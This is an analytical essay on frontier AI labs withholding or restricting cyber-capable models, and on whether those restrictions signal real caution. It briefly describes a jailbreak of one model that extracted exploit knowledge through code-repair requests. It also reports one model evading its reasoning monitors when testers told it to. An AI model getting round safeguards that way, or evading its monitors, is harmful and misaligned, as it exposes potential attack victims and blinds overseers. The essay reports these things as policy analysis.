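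A false alarm does less harm if the system hands the request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. A student who asks a harmless question about proteins still gets a good answer, though not the best one available. Anthropic could therefore set the classifiers to catch more. It acknowledged that they were stricter than ideal and would sometimes catch harmless requests. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch.

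Anthropic reported that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that average is a poor measure of their effect on the people who trigger them most. A biologist may get Opus 4.8 for most of the working day, while someone who writes marketing copy may never trigger the safeguards.

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. Seven days later it described its own safeguards as "robust enough for a general release".

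Such safeguards take more than a week to build, and Anthropic says these took months. The tests it cites also look like the end of a longer project. Outsiders in a bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses, searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of requests. One outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak methods, and the model complied with none of the requests. On 2 June, Anthropic may still have been waiting for the last of these results.

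Anthropic also seems to have relaxed its requirements. On 2 June it described the challenge as making safeguards both strong and precise enough. Fable 5's safeguards were strong but, by Anthropic's account, not precise. The company chose to release the model sooner "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards", a choice that didn't require a technical breakthrough.

Anthropic had also lowered its goal for the safeguards. In April it had hoped they would reliably prevent misuse. By June it thought that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, so it aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough for its staff to catch before anyone used them widely. This goal is more realistic, and the 30-day record of traffic supports it, but it means accepting that some attackers will get through for a while.

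The evidence for the safeguards was good but incomplete. Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in brief testing, and Anthropic released the model anyway. Anthropic later found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards but not those on Claude models, which suggests that Anthropic's safeguards at least stop unskilled users.

Fable 5 has been public since then, apart from an interruption when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access. Anthropic has also made its blocking more selective. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the later Claude Opus 5 hands cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 less often than Fable 5 does. The restriction on building exploits remains. Most people still cannot use Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards, and Penn gave no clear timeline for wider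 access.

### Thirteen days for Gemini 4 Argon

Google's restriction was much shorter. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that on 30 September 2026 Google announced it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for now. Selected Fairwind members and Google's own teams got a version without cyber guardrails.

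Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, reports that Google was preparing for a wider release by strengthening safeguards against cyberattacks and against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and adjusting them in response to early testers. Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for giving officials access to models before release. Kanchwala (2026), in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, reports that Google had not confirmed a date for the general launch.

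Google released the model more widely on 13 October. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, though consumers needed a paid subscription (Oberoi, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here, and it's not just for coders*). Google said the model was good at refusing to write malicious code. On the same day, Google expanded Fairwind to hundreds more partners, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026).

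Thirteen days is little time for repairs. Open-source maintainers took about two weeks on average just to design a patch for a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. A Fairwind member that found a flaw on the first day might have fixed it by 13 October, but many of its customers would not yet have installed the update.

The short wait would matter less if Argon's public safeguards work. Fairwind members would keep their advantage after the launch because their version helps with tasks the public one refuses. The public restriction would then have mainly given Google time to test and adjust the safeguards, and two weeks may be enough for that.

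Google had other reasons to hurry. Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quotes Reuters as reporting that the company was trying to regain ground against OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays. Google had also announced the public price on the day it restricted the model. The restriction therefore looks like a planned stage of the launch. It could still have been a sincere precaution, but Google probably had a rough end date in mind.

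### Releasing a model rated Critical

OpenAI's written procedure, the Preparedness Framework, requires stronger safeguards during development and before release for a model rated Critical for cyber ability. OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had received that rating and released the model on 3 September, though most customers had to wait at first because OpenAI was short of computing power.

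OpenAI can therefore release a model rated Critical if it judges that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It trained Astra to refuse more requests, added classifiers and monitoring, and applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky. It warned users that these checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work.

OpenAI published some of the measurements behind its judgement. In tests with jailbreaks for cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who made ten independent attempts against Astra, each with the same chance of success, would get at least one answer about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and classifiers and account bans are meant to stop people who keep trying, so the refusal rate alone isn't enough to judge whether the safeguards are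 adequate.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, because it can better control the written reasoning that the monitors read, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. Under the framework, it was up to OpenAI to decide whether this was acceptable.

### Stated conditions and discretion

A lab can end a restriction when a condition it announced beforehand is met, or when it thinks the time is right. If the lab announced a condition, outsiders can check whether it kept its word, and defenders can plan around the condition. Otherwise, both groups have to trust the lab's judgement and can't tell whether commercial pressure shortened the restriction.

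None of the three companies gave outsiders much to check. Anthropic said in April that it would wait for strong enough safeguards, but not how it would measure them. Google listed the work it would do before release, but its announcement didn't say what results would be good enough. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) later covered its safeguards and outside testing, but it came out with the model, so it can't serve as a condition set in advance. OpenAI gave outsiders the most to check because it had defined the level of ability that triggers stronger protections, but its standard for releasing such a model still depends on what "sufficiently" means.

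One condition that outsiders could check is that a named testing body fails to find a universal jailbreak in 500 hours with full access to the safeguards. Under that rule, Anthropic might have had to withhold Fable 5 in June, because the AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in much less time. Whether withholding it would have been better depends on how harmful the remaining jailbreaks were and how much users would have lost by waiting.

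Labs have decent reasons to avoid such precise promises. A rival may release an equally capable model the next day, leaving the restriction little purpose, or a new kind of attack may make the agreed test irrelevant. A company that has promised to release a model once it passes a test may also feel bound to do so even if its staff have new doubts.

Discretion can also make a restriction last too long. In November, OpenAI still hadn't extended the more permissive Astra to Blue users, and it gave no date or test for doing so. The delay may be sensible, since thousands of individuals are harder to supervise than a few businesses. But the people waiting can't tell whether OpenAI is still worried about misuse or has just given the work a low priority.

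When a lab announces a restriction, it could publish the test for lifting it and an expected date. It could reserve the right to depart from either, and explain publicly if it does. Software companies already accept a similar arrangement when researchers give them 90 days before publishing a flaw. Both sides know the deadline from the start and can agree to extend it.

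## When holding a model back is a believable signal

When a lab announces a restriction without a test for lifting it, outsiders have to decide how far to trust the lab, but they can't see whether its managers are careful. Every frontier lab says it takes safety seriously, and a careless one has at least as much reason to say so as a careful one. Economists call such statements *cheap talk*. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025) explain in *Undermining Mental Proof* that cheap talk stops working when people have a reason to lie, because listeners then dismiss even those who tell the truth.

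An act can be more convincing than a statement if it requires a sacrifice. The economist Michael Spence worked this out in 1973, using education as the example. An employer can't see how able an applicant is but can see a degree. If able students find the degree much easier to get than others do, only they will think it worth the effort, and the employer can treat it as evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing useful. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) gives a business example, in which a company shows that it is very profitable by paying dividends despite the extra tax.

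A *costly signal* is believable because sending it would be too expensive for someone who didn't mean it. A lab that gives up months of sales to keep a model away from criminals might be sending one.

### A careful lab and a careless one

Suppose outsiders can't tell a careful lab from a careless one. Each lab would gain 100 if outsiders believed it was careful, perhaps through loyal customers and lighter regulation. By withholding a model, the careful lab would lose 60 and the careless lab 140. (These figures are invented.) The careful lab therefore withholds its model and ends up 40 better off, while the careless lab releases its model because withholding it would leave the lab 40 worse off. Outsiders can then conclude that a lab that withholds a model is careful, because the reward for being believed is greater than the careful lab's loss and smaller than the careless lab's.

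The same delay can cost the two labs different amounts even if both lose 140 in sales. The careful lab also cares about the attacks that the delay prevents. If it values preventing them at 80, its net cost is 60, while the careless lab counts only the lost sales, so its cost is 140.

Holding a model back can also cost companies different amounts for reasons unrelated to how careful they are. A company with large profits from other products can give up one model's revenue more easily than a start-up can, so Google's restriction of Gemini 4 Argon may show mainly that Google is rich. Biologists explain the peacock's tail in a similar way. Wojtowicz and DeDeo note that an animal able to waste resources shows that it has plenty.

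The reward can also differ between labs. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It points out that an aggressive country may gain more from being trusted than a restrained one would, because trust gives it time to become strong enough to attack. Likewise, a careless lab might value light regulation at 150, while a careful lab values it at 100 because it would follow strict rules anyway. The careless lab would then withhold its model, losing 140, and still come out ahead.

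Publicity makes it easier for a careless lab to imitate a careful one. If withholding a model brings attention worth 50, the careful lab's net loss from withholding falls from 60 to 10, and the careless lab's falls from 140 to 90. Because 90 is less than the reward of 100, the careless lab also withholds its model, and outsiders can no longer tell the two labs apart.

Outsiders would probably notice this and trust restrictions less, which would shrink the reward. Suppose half of all labs are careful, and the reward is proportional to outsiders' confidence that a lab that withholds a model is careful, reaching 100 at full confidence. If publicity is worth 50, a careless lab breaks even when confidence is 90%, because the 90 it gains in trust and the 50 in publicity equal the 140 it loses by withholding. Confidence settles at 90% if one in nine careless labs also withholds, so a restriction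 is still evidence of care, though weaker. If publicity is worth more than 90, every careless lab withholds, and confidence falls to 50%, which is what it would be without any restriction.

### Four ways to pay

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways a country's leaders can make a threat or promise believable. They can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, or tie their hands by making a commitment that their public would punish them for breaking. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, found two more by asking when the sender of a signal incurs its cost and whether the sender's later conduct changes that cost. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report for the research centre CSET.

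| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only for breaking its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk cost | At once | No | Building a large testing facility |
| Installment cost | Later, often repeatedly | No | Keeping long-term accounts of how data centres use AI chips |
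| Reducible cost | At once | Yes, the sender can earn some of it back | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

A lab that withholds a model bears most of the cost in installments, as lost sales each month. It can end these losses at any time by releasing the model. Quek notes that installment costs may need to be backed by a promise that the sender would suffer for breaking. If a lab announces a six-month restriction but would face no penalty for ending it after six weeks, outsiders should count on only six weeks.

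Spending on safeguards is closer to a reducible cost. The lab pays for classifiers and testing first, then earns the money back by selling a model it can release more safely. Unlike simply giving up revenue, this gives the lab a reason to finish the work.

Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read about a country threatening war over a piece of territory and judged how likely it was to carry out the threat. The threat cost the country 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. Sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands made the threat more believable than one that cost nothing when the cost was 10, but not when it was 2. Reducible costs made it more believable at both levels.

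If people judge AI companies the way Quek's participants judged threats between imaginary countries, a short restriction will persuade hardly anyone. Google withheld Argon from the public for just thirteen days, and it had already announced the model's price. But a company promising restraint differs from a country making a threat, so Quek's result may not apply to AI companies.

### What a lab tells people by withholding a model

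A lab that withholds a model over misuse tells people that it is careful, that its model is powerful, and that danger is near. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, points out that different audiences can take different meanings from the same signal. A regulator may care most about whether the lab is careful, and an investor about how powerful the model is. A hospital's security team mainly needs to know how soon criminals will have something similar.

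The claim that a model is powerful can easily serve as advertising. Every AI company says its latest model is excellent, so customers discount the praise. A company that says its model is too dangerous to sell gets more attention, and while it withholds the model, most customers can't try it and be disappointed.

The lost revenue may even make a lab's claim that its model is powerful more believable than its claim to be careful. Wojtowicz and DeDeo include lavish, uninformative advertising among the things signalling theory explains. A company that pays for such advertising must expect its product to sell well enough to repay the money. A lab that gives up two months of sales may be just as confident that customers will still want the model afterwards. The expensive delay may therefore show that the lab is sincere, but only about the quality of its product.

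The warning helps defenders prepare, but also shows rivals and criminals what is now possible. It can also help the lab's sales, because organisations that expect attacks soon have more reason to buy protection from the company that warned them.

Outsiders could eventually check two of the three claims about Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute's tests confirmed that the model was unusually good at hacking, and by November the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up, so Anthropic was right that similar abilities would spread soon. Neither fact shows that Anthropic was careful, because a careless lab could have built the same model and made the same accurate forecast.

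### The delay of the first Claude

Anthropic had a working version of its first Claude model in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, but did not release it until March 2023. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner treated this delay as a costly signal. They wrote that Anthropic had shown its "willingness to avoid exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to set off, in a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. They classed the revenue Anthropic might lose as an installment cost. They thought OpenAI had been less successful with its GPT-4 system card, which detailed that model's risks.

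Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a similar account on a podcast in February 2026. According to NDTV, he said the company had feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. The delay was "very commercially expensive", he said, and probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, but it may have given the world a few more months.

Anthropic delayed Claude because it was worried about a race between companies, not about what users would do with the model, so the delay was not strictly an anticipatory restriction. As a signal of care, though, it has one clear advantage over the Mythos Preview decision, because few people had heard of Anthropic in 2022 and the company probably got little publicity from the delay.

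A weakness of this argument is that Anthropic may not have expected the loss. A loss is evidence of a company's intentions only if the company expected it, and before ChatGPT nobody knew how many people wanted a chatbot. The CSET report itself warns that signals can be costly by accident. Amodei said that Anthropic could see how powerful the models were, which suggests that it had some idea of what it was giving up, but that is the company's own account, given years later when the story was good for its reputation.

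Some observers suspect that people at OpenAI launched ChatGPT partly because they had heard how good Claude was. If so, the delay in releasing Claude slowed the race less than Anthropic hoped, though it could still have been sincere.

The paper caused trouble at OpenAI because it praised a competitor and one of its co-authors, Helen Toner, sat on OpenAI's board. Futurism, citing the New York Times, says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Toner to discuss it. The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing* adds that Altman reprimanded Toner over the paper and tried to remove her from the board.

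According to The Decoder, The New Yorker's source said Altman had misrepresented some directors' views to others to build support for removing Toner. Altman reportedly called the approach "ham-fisted" but not manipulative. In November 2023, Toner and three other directors fired Altman after losing trust in him more generally. He returned after four and a half days, and Toner lost her seat.

If these accounts are accurate, the head of a leading lab thought a comparison that made the lab look less cautious than a rival was worth a serious fight. A reputation for care is evidently valuable to a lab, so a careless lab might want to fake one.

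### What Anthropic gave up with Mythos Preview

By early April 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $30 billion a year, up from $9 billion at the end of December. If releasing Mythos Preview publicly would have raised revenue by 10%, withholding it for the 63 days before Claude Fable 5 came out cost the company roughly $520 million. The 10% is a guess, but the loss could plausibly have been large.

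Sceptics offer other explanations for the restriction: marketing, a shortage of computing power, and Anthropic's coming share sale. Each would also mean that Anthropic gave up less by restricting the model, so outsiders could learn less from the restriction.

Altman called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing", but he has an interest in criticizing Anthropic because he runs its main competitor, and OpenAI withheld its own cyber model from the public in the same month. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who has no such interest, describes a seven-year pattern of "scare, hype, release" in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*. That pattern would have begun with OpenAI's contested handling of GPT-2. But a sincere lab would also warn people about a dangerous model, attract attention whether it wanted to or not, and release the model once its safeguards were ready.

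Dianne Penn told Fortune that Anthropic released Fable 5 because it felt more confident in its safeguards (*Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026). That explanation also doesn't settle whether the earlier restriction was sincere, because a company that had only wanted publicity would have said the same.

Anthropic's disclosure of the model's weaknesses is better evidence. When testers removed two flaws from the Firefox test, Mythos Preview's rate of full success fell from 72% to 4.4%. A company that only wanted to frighten people would probably have left that out. Anthropic may also have expected someone to find out, so the disclosure makes pure marketing less likely but doesn't rule out a marketing motive.

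Others suspect that Anthropic held Mythos back because it lacked the chips. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI sent some investors a note about its computing advantage just after Anthropic announced Mythos. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI estimated that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025, compared with Anthropic's 1.4, and described its rival as short of computing power. The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic* notes that some observers doubted Anthropic's safety explanation. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* sets out the theory that Mythos was huge and expensive to run, and that new computing deals may later have made it possible to release Fable 5.

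OpenAI had an obvious reason to tell investors this, but it could still be true. Anthropic charged 60% less for Mythos 5 in June than it had for Mythos Preview, as you would expect if the model had become cheaper to run or chips had become easier to get. In a shortage, Anthropic would have had to turn away some customers who paid for other models in order to sell Mythos Preview, so the restriction would have cost it far less than $520 million, perhaps close to nothing.

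A chip shortage doesn't explain how Anthropic chose its partners, though. A company that is only short of chips can raise its price until demand falls, but Anthropic offered free credits to organisations it selected for the software they maintain.

A shortage of chips explains even less of what happened after June. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, a request takes about as much computing power with the cyber safeguards as without them. Anthropic therefore saves almost no computing power by keeping the less restricted version from the public, yet it has continued to do so. A shortage may well have influenced the decision in April, but concern about misuse, or at least about being blamed for it, explains the remaining restriction much better.

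The share sale is harder to assess. Quartz reported that both companies were moving towards one in April, and Anthropic went public in November. Investors might pay more for a company whose model sounds extraordinarily powerful, and still more if the company also seems responsible. But a company preparing to sell shares usually wants as much revenue as possible, and an empty claim about its technology could lead to shareholder lawsuits.

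*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* sets Anthropic's pledges and warnings beside its rising valuation, but declines to call the warnings marketing, because a timeline can't show what people intended. A favourable opinion of the model can't show intent either. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* found that Fable 5 made other models feel "small and dumb" and accepted that the cautious roll-out was justified. That supports Anthropic's claim about the model's power, but a company that cared only about its share price could have made the same claim and been right.

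Internal records from before 7 April would be the most useful evidence. If staff had planned a public launch, had enough chips for it, and cancelled it after the hacking tests, the safety explanation would be much stronger. If capacity plans never included a public launch, a chip shortage would be a more likely explanation. If the announcement was ready before the test results, marketing would be more likely.

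Anthropic's later behaviour can also help show why it restricted this model. The share sale no longer gives it a reason to hold back its next dangerous model, although a listed company still cares about its share price. If it restricts that model too, at a time when it has plenty of chips, the three alternatives will explain less of its behaviour. For now, the most likely explanation is that Anthropic restricted the model partly because it feared misuse, and that other circumstances made doing so less of a sacrifice than it looked. The restriction is therefore some evidence, though not strong evidence, that Anthropic is careful.

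### Making restraint easier to believe

Outside testing makes bluffing riskier. In the example with publicity worth 50, the careless lab gained only 10 by imitating the careful one. If exposure would make it lose the reward of 100, imitation leaves it worse off on average when the chance of exposure is above 10%.

Anthropic's written answers to the U.S. Congress (2025) describe an agreement from August 2024 that lets CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examine its models for dangerous abilities before and after release. CAISI could notice if a supposedly dangerous model had only ordinary abilities. But the agreement is voluntary, and a test of a model's abilities can't show why the company withheld it. Tests of the safeguards are better evidence of how careful the company is, because a careless lab would probably spend less on them.

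Published criteria help for a similar reason. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical, outsiders could compare the rating with a definition the company had already published. Detailed documentation helps too. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* notes that the system card for Mythos Preview ran to 244 pages, even though Anthropic was not planning to release the model publicly. Such a document can also advertise the model, but a long one full of test results gives critics many chances to catch the company exaggerating.

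A commitment is more convincing if a lab makes it before knowing what it will have to give up. If a policy from two years ago requires a restriction, the lab can't easily have timed the restriction to suit a share sale. Anthropic's policy didn't require the Mythos Preview decision, so outsiders can't use the policy to rule out convenient timing.

Early promises are still only as credible as the penalty for breaking them. Patell and Guest discuss having a country place assets in escrow, which it would lose if it broke its commitment and recover if it kept it. A lab could similarly deposit, say, $500 million with a third party and forfeit the money if it released a model before the model passed an agreed test. The deposit would be a reducible cost, the kind that worked even at low levels in Quek's experiment. Patell and Guest admit that such arrangements are unfamiliar, and a lab might reasonably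 worry about being held to a test that had become obsolete.

Restraint is especially persuasive when it brings the lab no publicity, but outsiders can't give a lab credit for something they don't know about. Quiet restraint becomes useful evidence when it comes to light later, preferably through a source other than the company's chief executive, such as an audit or a court case.

Secrecy doesn't make a restriction a believable signal if the lab gains from it in some other way. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that Fable 5 has safeguards against helping with the development of frontier AI models. Anthropic at first planned to make them invisible, so that users would not know when a weaker model had answered them. The company said it was worried about AI development speeding up, but critics suspected it wanted to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic would not have won much goodwill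 with a limit that users couldn't see, but it might have benefited from slower rivals.

Outsiders will also learn less from a restriction as restrictions become common. By late April 2026, TIME was calling "too dangerous to release" the new normal in AI, according to CSET's notice. Rosenstock argues that a signal's meaning depends partly on the signals people don't send, and can change once people learn to exploit it. If nearly every lab restricts its strongest models, one more restriction hardly distinguishes a careful lab from a careless one. Outsiders would then learn more about a lab that released a very capable model without restrictions than about the labs that followed the custom.

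### When a lab's aims change

In Fearon's mathematical model, leaders who send a costly signal are never bluffing. In such models, the sender's aims usually stay the same. Patell and Guest call it the *type shift* problem when those aims change in practice. New people may take over, or the same people may come to want different things, especially as they gain power, so a signal that was honest when sent can be misleading a few years later.

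Anthropic's promise to pause development if it could not keep its models safe may be an example. In February 2026, the company replaced the promise with a commitment only to match its competitors' safety efforts, according to The Next Web. In June, the Center for AI Safety reports, Anthropic indicated that it would not pause alone, because a slowdown by one company would help the least cautious ones catch up.

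Anthropic may be as careful as before and may have changed its policy because it concluded that pausing alone would not achieve the same aims. Days after the change, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, following the company's refusal to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A company that had given up on restraint would probably have avoided that dispute. Still, whatever the reason for the change, people could no longer rely on the promise to pause.

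Growth can weaken a commitment even if nobody's aims change. Patell and Guest warn that sums that look very large today may seem trivial once AI has made its owners much richer. A $500 million penalty would have equaled about 20 days of Anthropic's revenue when the company was bringing in $9 billion a year, and would equal about six days at $30 billion a year.

Old signals therefore deserve less weight than recent ones. If outsiders were certain in 2022 that Anthropic was careful, and a careful lab has a 15% chance each year of ceasing to be so, the chance that Anthropic was still careful in 2026 would be about 52%. The delay of the first Claude, even if it was sincere, would then be weak evidence of how careful the company was when it withheld Mythos Preview.

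Patell and Guest suggest that countries can partly solve this problem through continuing diplomacy, because regular contact provides fresh evidence about their aims. Labs could do something similar by letting the same outside body inspect their safeguards every few months, including when they have no new model to promote.

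## How governments, markets and the public have reacted

When a lab restricts a model, outsiders can draw conclusions the lab never intended. In the eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the US government forced two of the company's models offline, Bitcoin's price crashed during a scare about AI and encryption, and most Americans told pollsters that AI was developing too fast. All of this followed warnings from AI companies, but the warnings may not have caused it.

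### From a warning to government vetting

US officials grew more concerned about AI and hacking after Anthropic's April announcement, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of technology and science advisers, recalled on a podcast that Dario Amodei had come to Washington that month and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks saw some truth in this but complained that Amodei had got everyone really worried.

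The phrase "cyber weapon" is Sacks's paraphrase of Amodei's warning. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) recounts that Sacks had been arguing publicly with Anthropic since 2025. His remark is better evidence of how an influential adviser understood the warning than of what Amodei said.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for examining the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before their public release. Officials were still working out the details when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later.

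The order came after Anthropic's warning, but the model's abilities might have worried officials anyway. Britain's AI Security Institute had confirmed those abilities in its own tests. Other governments were also paying attention. Anthropic's June expansion of Project Glasswing included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* describes a joint warning that month from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. The warning did not mention any AI company.

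The White House did not act on all of Anthropic's warnings. On 4 June the company published a report on AI systems that could design their own successors, and called on leading labs in several countries to slow down or pause together. The administration did not support the idea, and Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking government help to protect its own position. Officials were more willing to act on the danger of hacking, which they could address without slowing American development.

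### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the two models came out, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using them. The department used export controls, which normally limit what companies may send or show to foreigners. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Free Press Journal reports it took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to separate foreign users from Americans in time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

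The government's stated reason was a jailbreak of Fable 5. According to thezvi's *AI #173*, officials had heard about it from Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. They called Amodei, who explained why he saw no need to shut the model down. The officials later complained that he had not taken the problem seriously enough.

According to thezvi, the method was to ask Fable 5 to fix insecure code. The model would refuse to attack a server but would repair a program. An attacker could then work out the flaw from the repair, which makes code repair a dual-use capability. In the demonstration, Fable 5 found flaws that the older Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also found easily.

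Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for the AI security company Corridor, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis.

Stamos did not cite a survey for that claim about the industry, and officials may have had evidence he had not seen, since the government has never published its letter to Anthropic. But he was right to compare the model with others. If attackers could get the same help elsewhere, the order did little to hinder them and still deprived Anthropic's customers of the whole model.

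On 26 June the government partly reversed itself by letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, but the letter announcing this did not mention any change for Fable 5, as Fortune (2026) reported. For several days, selected organisations could therefore use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while the public could not use the safer Fable 5. Officials could check a short list of organisations but not millions of users.

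Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce. According to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, Anthropic had added more safeguards.

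Thezvi argued during the ban that no fix was possible, because a model that writes secure code has to recognise insecure code. Extra safeguards could still have made this method slower or easier to detect. Officials may also have settled for less than they first demanded. Outsiders can't compare what the government asked for with what it got as long as the original letter stays secret.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

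On the day the government partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request. About 20 customers, all approved by the administration, could use it at first. OpenAI accepted this as a temporary step and expected a wider release within weeks, but objected to making such a process "the long-term default".

OpenAI also gave its own reasons for a gradual release. It said that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks and did not cross the company's risk threshold, but might pose unforeseen risks when combined with other tools. The case therefore mixes anticipatory restriction with government pressure. OpenAI might have released Sol in stages without that pressure, but it would probably have started with more than 20 customers, since it considered the model below its threshold.

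Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were deciding company by company who could use the newest models, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Critics of Project Glasswing had complained that a private company was making choices that belonged to a public body. The government did make the choice for Sol, but neither it nor OpenAI named the customers at the time, and a small security firm that wanted access was no better off than under Glasswing.

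The government's role continued after the summer in a milder form. Google took part in the voluntary process for pre-release access when it launched Gemini 4 Argon in the autumn. That process gives officials time to test a model, which is a much smaller concession than letting them approve each customer.

### Whether Anthropic supplied the case against itself

Some observers think Anthropic brought the June order on itself. The newsletter writer twmrg, in *The Munition in Every Press Release*, suggests that Anthropic's years of warnings had given the government a ready-made case for the order. After saying publicly that Mythos was too capable for an ordinary release, Anthropic would have struggled to argue that its capability was not worth controlling.

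Twmrg compares this with the 1990s, when the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies advertised the strength of their products, which was also the government's reason for restricting exports. The companies fought the rules for years, while some sold deliberately weakened versions abroad.

The theory would explain how Commerce could act so quickly on uncertain legal ground. Twmrg cites analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, who found that the department had relied on part of a 2018 export law that nobody had used this way before. Being able to quote the company would help an official make a new legal argument.

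But twmrg calls the essay speculative and gives good reasons to doubt it. By Anthropic's account, the letter referred to a jailbreak and unspecified security concerns, not to the company's publicity. The jailbreak report was new, while Anthropic's language had not changed noticeably in the days before 12 June. The government also had an older quarrel with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply chain risk in February, more than a month before the Mythos announcement.

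Twmrg proposed watching whether labs that hadn't used Anthropic's language would face similar treatment. OpenAI soon did, although it had said that Sol was below its risk threshold. Evidently, the government may step in even if a lab hasn't called its model too dangerous to release. It still treated Anthropic more harshly, issuing an order after launch, while OpenAI got a request before launch. That could reflect Anthropic's warnings, its dispute with the Pentagon, or the fact that its models were already public.

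The warnings most likely mattered together with the jailbreak report. Anthropic had said that the underlying model was dangerous without safeguards, and Amazon's report suggested that people could get past them. An official who believed both would see a reason to act, though neither alone would have been enough. Stamos's criticism still applies here, because getting past the safeguards matters little if people only get help that other models already give.

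Other labs may conclude from the episode that they should say less about what their models can do. Twmrg recognises that this would be worse for everyone, because the public and the government would have no way to judge the risk. A government that wants candid warnings must not leave companies that give them worse off than companies that keep quiet.

### The cryptography scare

On 2 December, before the AI companies had explained themselves, three US cybersecurity bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that the companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They added that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). In a separate notice the same day, the NSA urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum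 cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.

The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the NSA's notice called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, and that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two accounts. They may be compatible, though few readers would have worked out why. A spy agency can copy encrypted messages today and read them years later, so a weakness that doesn't threaten ordinary bank customers this month could still be serious for military secrets.

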